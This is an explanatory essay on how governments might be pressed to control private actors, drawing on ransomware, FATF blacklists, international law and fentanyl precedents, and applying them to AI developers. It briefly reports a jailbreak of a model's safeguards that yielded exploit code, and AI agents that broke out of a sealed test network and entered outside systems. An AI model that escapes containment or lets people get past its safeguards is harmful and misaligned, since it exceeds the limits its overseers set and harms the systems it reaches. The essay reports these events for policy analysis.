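Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. Many operate from Russia, which has mostly left them alone as long as they attack foreigners. In July 2021 one of them, REvil, attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, as many as 1,500 businesses. President Biden called Vladimir Putin, said the United States expected Russia to act against criminals on its soil, and told reporters there would be consequences if it didn't.

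On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 members of REvil, at the request of the United States. The raids came six months after the threat and look like indirect deterrence working. But Russia then had more than 100,000 troops on Ukraine's borders and was bargaining with Washington, so the arrests may have been an offer or a reminder of the value of Russian cooperation. Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and in April a Russian official said the United States had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity.

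Russian courts eventually sentenced eight of the men, mainly over stolen payment-card data and not for extorting companies abroad. Four received between four and a half and six years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released for time already served. Ransom payments worldwide fell in 2022 and then passed $1 billion in 2023, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Possible causes of the fall include victims refusing to pay and the disruption of the war. One set of arrests didn't amount to a policy, and Russia lost its reason to make more when its relationship with the United States broke down.

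Police can arrest a gang because its members know what they are doing. But to prevent an accident, A's government would have to supervise companies that have broken no law, and do it every week, even when no one abroad was complaining.

### Blacklists of lax governments

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes closer to that kind of supervision. It sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and it publishes lists of countries with poor controls. A country on its "grey list" agrees to make specific reforms and leaves the list when it has completed them. FATF acts against weak controls without waiting for a particular crime, so this is a practice-based rule for governments. Its members give up little to punish a listed country, because banks and investors become wary of it on their own.

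Economists have measured several of the steps.

| Step | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Listing hurts the country | Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP (Kida and Paetzold, IMF, 2021). An earlier study of bank messages found 7% to 10% fewer payments into listed countries |
| The government changes its laws | Listed countries made the financing of terrorism a crime sooner than others (Julia Morse, 2019) |
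| Firms take more care | In FATF's own 2022 review, 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, but 97% of the 120 assessed had low or moderate success in getting banks and other firms to take preventive measures |
| Less money is laundered | No reliable measure exists |

FATF doesn't pick countries at random, so some of the capital might have left anyway. Even so, it is plausible that the pressure changed what governments wrote down and had much less effect on firms. The process was most effective in Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In February 2020 a Pakistani court jailed Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks and whom Pakistan had repeatedly detained and released.

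A similar list for AI could name countries that don't require sealed networks for testing attack agents. But FATF has never put the United States on its lists, although its assessors gave American rules on shell company ownership failing ratings in 2006 and 2016. An AI list that left out the two countries with most of the frontier developers would be nearly empty.

### What governments owe each other

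International law imposes a duty that resembles indirect deterrence. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Although Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because nobody could have laid them without its knowledge and it had warned nobody. The court said every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

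The court added two points that would matter to country B. A state's control of its territory doesn't by itself show that it knew what was happening there, but a victim that can't collect evidence inside another country may rely more freely on inference.

On the day of the break-in, A's government did not know about the agent, so the port case probably falls outside the Corfu rule. After B's ambassador called, A knew, so failing to stop a second attack would be a breach. Later cases set a stricter standard. In a 2010 dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the same court said that due diligence means having appropriate rules, enforcing them and monitoring both public and private operators. Due diligence is therefore a negligence rule for governments, and A might have broken it before the test began.

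The law isn't settled on whether this stricter version covers AI agents. In 2015 UN members endorsed a norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts through computer networks, but the norm is voluntary. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard due diligence as binding in cyberspace, while Britain and Israel doubt that it is. No international court has applied due diligence to a private company's AI system.

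One case of private pollution has gone through every step. From the 1920s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada accepted responsibility and paid, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the weather. The tribunal could do this because Canada had agreed to arbitrate, scientists had measured the fumes for years, and the engineers knew how to reduce them.

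Under a 1972 convention, a state is strictly liable for damage on the ground caused by any space object launched from its territory, even if a private company owns it. The United States requires its companies to have a licence, and normally insurance, before they launch a rocket. A similar treaty for AI agents would give A's government the same reason to license tests.

The law also limits how B may respond. If A has breached its duty, B may suspend some of its own obligations to A, but only in proportion and only to make A comply, not to punish it. B must stop once A has complied. B does not need a breach by A to justify measures that break no obligation, such as cancelling a state visit.

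### What Washington can do, and has done

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can stop a model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude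 Mythos 5* that this was the first known use of American export controls in this way.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised officials earlier access to future models. The Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added the safeguard within 18 days of coming under government pressure.

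It is less clear whether the order rewarded care. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and that its safeguards were stronger than those of any earlier release. Anthropic is an interested party, but if it is right, the order fell on a relatively careful developer. In the model of carelessness, a penalty that is as likely to hit careful developers as careless ones gives nobody a reason to take care.

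The order also concerned who could use a released model. Export controls on customers would not have secured the test network that OpenAI's agents broke out of a month later, and no similar federal order is publicly known to have followed that break-in. The June order's terms would also have shut out foreign governments' testers, including the British testers who had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before release.

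Washington's other measures are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June lets companies submit their strongest models for government review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The consultancy EY says that the administration had shelved an earlier draft after officials and industry worried about its effect on innovation. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

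The White House accord of September calls for its six signatories to have internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord states only that putting these steps into law may make sense "over time". On 3 December officials and the companies set a deadline of the end of 2026 for each company to hire an auditor and 31 January 2027 for it to have minimum standards for its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One aim of the controls is to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", which describes the port case.

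Existing law could supply the penalties that the accord lacks. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. It also describes a White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply. Both Trump and the commission's chairman have said they will enforce existing laws strictly.

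At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. In August 2025 he had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought unfair to American technology companies. A small country that threatened Washington over a stray AI agent would have to expect a threat in return, and its own threat would fail to make Washington act.

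### What Beijing can do

China has stronger formal powers over its companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice companies wait for approval before they launch, so the filing works like a licence. The internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test a model with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

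These rules mostly govern the output that models give Chinese users, including whether it conforms to "core socialist values". They exempt research and development that doesn't provide services to the public, so the test in the port case wouldn't require a filing. A September 2025 government framework lists loss of control among the risks of AI, but it isn't binding.

Beijing has other ways to stop a company. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. Chinese companies therefore have reason to respond quickly if officials decide that sealed test networks matter. But officials may care more about control than about foreign victims. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it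 to the foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry. That case might make engineers hesitate to warn a foreign port.

### Foreign complaints

Neither government is publicly known to have used its powers over an AI company because another government complained. Washington issued its June order in response to a report by an American company, and the aim was to keep foreigners out. After the Medicare break-in, Australia rebuked OpenAI and began writing its own laws. California, rather than the federal government, took the company to court. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the new dialogue with China to include an exchange of best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik. The dialogue gives each government a place to complain but commits neither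 to act.

In other fields, China has shown that it can restrain its companies when another country presses it to. For years the United States asked China to stop its chemical companies from shipping fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, to American buyers. In December 2018, in the middle of a trade war, Xi Jinping promised Trump that China would control the whole class of fentanyl drugs, and the ban took effect the following May. Direct shipments fell sharply, but Chinese companies kept selling the ingredients to Mexican gangs, which made the drug themselves, and American deaths from synthetic opioids more than doubled between 2018 and 2021. In August 2022 China suspended cooperation on drugs because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs over fentanyl, and that November he halved them after China agreed to restrict exports of ingredients.

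This is probably the closest precedent for B's threat, since a foreign government used economic pressure to make a strong state control its own private companies. China did what it had agreed to do, but the trade moved to products the ban didn't cover.
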